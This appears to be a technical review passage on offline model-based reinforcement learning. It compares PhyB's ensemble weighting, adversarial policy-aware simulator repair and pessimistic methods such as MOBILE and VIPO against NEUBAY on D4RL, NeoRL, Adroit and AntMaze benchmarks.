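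A penalty reduces an ensemble's predictions to one number per step. PhyB (posterior hybrid Bayesian belief), a method by Lin and colleagues, keeps more of this information. Lin and colleagues object that methods with an ensemble penalty train the simulator and the policy towards separate goals, so policy optimisation never accounts for the uncertainty about which model is right.

For each state and action, PhyB computes the expected value of the next state under every model in the ensemble. It keeps the k models with the lowest values qᵢ and averages them with weights proportional to exp(−qᵢ/ν). A small ν puts nearly all the weight on the model with the lowest value, and a large ν weights the k models almost equally.

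Suppose five models estimate the value of the next state at 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. With k = 3 and ν = 4, PhyB weights the lowest three by 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 for these estimates, which gives a value of 3.8. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average, roughly as MOBILE does, gives 4.2. If the estimates are instead 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12, the average and standard deviation are unchanged, so the subtraction still gives 4.2, but PhyB gives 4.8. The standard deviation penalises one unusually high estimate as heavily as one unusually low one, while PhyB mostly ignores the high one.

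PhyB is therefore a different form of pessimism. Lin and colleagues prove that its value estimates rise when k grows and fall when the ensemble grows, so k and the ensemble size together control the amount of pessimism, as a penalty weight would. They also describe the estimate as a strict lower bound on the true return if the true model is certain to be in the ensemble, but their theorem supports this only when k is 1. For larger k, it allows an overestimate of up to νγ log k/(1−γ). In the example, 3.8 is too high if the model that answered 2 is the correct one. The condition itself is also doubtful, because a learned network is never an exact copy of a real robot.

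PhyB ranks the models again at every step, so it does not follow one model through a rollout either. Suppose one model predicts that a robot will slip on gravel but not on ice, and another predicts the reverse. Each predicts one slip on a route that crosses both. PhyB with k = 1 plans for two slips, which neither model predicts, whereas NEUBAY would simulate each model's version of the route. Lin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on D4RL and on tasks with random outcomes, using fixed settings throughout. Fixed settings would be an advantage for a user who cannot test policies on the real system.

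### Repairing the simulator where policies exploit it

The fourth alternative changes the simulator. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong goal, because a simulator can be 99% accurate and still fail at one transition that a policy learns to visit again and again. They look for the simulator that minimises

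the largest value, over all policies π, of |true return of π − simulated return of π|

This is a game between the simulator and an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated return is least accurate. The main theoretical result is that this search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary trains on a reward equal to the simulator's one-step error, as estimated by a separate network called the critic. This is plausible because, by the telescoping lemma, the gap between a policy's simulated and real returns is a discounted sum of one-step errors. The adversary therefore receives a bonus for finding errors, whereas a penalised policy receives −λu for entering an uncertain region.

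The adversary shows where real data would be most useful. The algorithm collects real transitions there, retrains the simulator on them, and repeats. Dann and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this loop converges. In continuous-control experiments, mainly on a controlled two-dimensional task, prediction error fell by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered to policies. Policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best possible real performance.

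Errors that do not change the return also have no effect on their objective. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the camera image poorly but is still perfect for control. A penalty on ensemble disagreement about the image might needlessly keep a robot away from the television.

The method needs real data from the regions where the simulator is most misleading, so failed trials there have to be acceptable. With a fixed dataset, the adversary can identify where the simulator is suspect, but there may be no data from those regions to repair it. Even if repairs halved the error there, training would still produce policies that exploit the remaining errors. A penalty could discourage this, so the two approaches are complementary.

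### Current benchmark scores

The table gives average scores from Ni and colleagues' comparisons, except for RAVL, whose average comes from the results of Sims and colleagues. VIPO, ADMPO, MoMo, MOBILE and MOPO are pessimistic methods that use a learned simulator. LEQ also uses one, and trains its value network to give deliberately low estimates. The Adroit and AntMaze columns include all six datasets of each benchmark.

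| Method | D4RL, three robots | NeoRL | Adroit | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPO | 83.6 | 73.3 | – | – |
| ADMPO | 81.0 | 64.0 | – | 37.7 |
| MoMo | 80.9 | – | 28.1 | – |
| NEUBAY (no penalty) | 80.1 | 64.7 | 21.1 | 28.9 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 60.7 | 20.8 | 0.0 or 28.9 |
| RAVL (no dynamics penalty) | 77.3 | – | – | – |
| LEQ | 76.9 | 63.6 | – | 64.9 |
| MOPO | 70.3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | – |

Pessimistic methods lead every column, but NEUBAY is close behind in the first. The whole gap between VIPO and NEUBAY there comes from hopper medium, where VIPO scored 107.7 and NEUBAY 54.2. Without that dataset, NEUBAY would lead 82.5 to 81.4. Adding a penalty to NEUBAY also nearly doubled its score on hopper medium. On NeoRL, VIPO's lead is much larger and does not depend on one dataset.

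Differences of a few points in this table mean little, because Ni and colleagues took most of the scores from other papers that used different procedures. MOPO, MOBILE, ADMPO and VIPO trained for three million updates, NEUBAY for two million on the D4RL robots and LEQ for one million. Ni and colleagues chose NEUBAY's two main settings for each dataset by testing policies in the target system, as is common in this field. On each D4RL dataset they searched over five learning rates and three shares of real data.

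Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. The two AntMaze scores for MOBILE come from two papers that tuned it differently. MOPO averages 70.3 here after retuning, about twice its average in the comparison by Rigter and colleagues. (Its 2020 scores are not comparable, because they come from an older version of the recordings.)

The averages also don't show how much the results vary between training runs. On walker2d medium, NEUBAY scored 106.4, the highest of any method, with a standard deviation of 23.0 over six runs. VIPO scored 93.1 with a standard deviation of 1.8. Someone who can train only one policy and cannot test it might reasonably prefer VIPO.

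### What pessimism costs, and when it pays

A penalty hurts performance most when the recorded behaviour is poor, because the policy has to depart from that behaviour to do well. On a hammering task whose recordings average 0.7 out of 100, NEUBAY scored 14.4 and the best other method 5.0. On the random walker2d data it scored 34.1, against 27.9 for the best pessimistic method. Adding strong penalties to NEUBAY made it clearly worse on six of eight low-quality datasets.

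If the recordings show only one way of doing a task, uncertainty is low along that path and high elsewhere, so a policy trained with a large penalty weight λ will mostly imitate the recordings. This is an advantage when the recordings are good. One Adroit dataset contains a few thousand steps of people twirling a pen with a robot hand. Plain imitation scored 71.0 on it, and ReBRAC, which uses no simulator and stays close to the recorded actions, scored 103.2. NEUBAY scored 20.8 without a penalty and 35.9 with the best penalty.

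Ni and colleagues found the same pattern across their 33 datasets. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with poor behaviour and 5 of the 7 with fair behaviour and moderately varied data, but only 3 of the 15 with fair behaviour and narrow data. They suspect that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly when the data are narrow. Adding a penalty does not always help. It made the results on AntMaze much worse, although LEQ did well there with a different kind of pessimism.

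Using the simulator can make a policy imitate the recorded data less, even when the method stays pessimistic. EDAC, the source of RAVL's pessimism, trains its value networks only on recorded actions, so any unfamiliar action gets a low value. RAVL trains them on simulated rollouts in which the policy tries its own actions, so only states that those rollouts cannot reach get low values. On halfcheetah, this raised the score from 65.9 to 78.7 on the medium data and from 61.3 to 74.9 on the mixed data.

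It also matters whether the robot can recover from a failed attempt. A policy with a memory learns which model is right by trying things, which helps if there is time left in the episode to use what it learned. A robot arm that drops a block can pick it up again, but a walking robot that tests an unfamiliar step at the top of a staircase may get only one attempt. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest bringing back the penalty where safety is critical. Averaging over models discourages the policy from trying that step only if some models predict a fall, and networks trained on recordings without falls may all predict that the robot stays upright.
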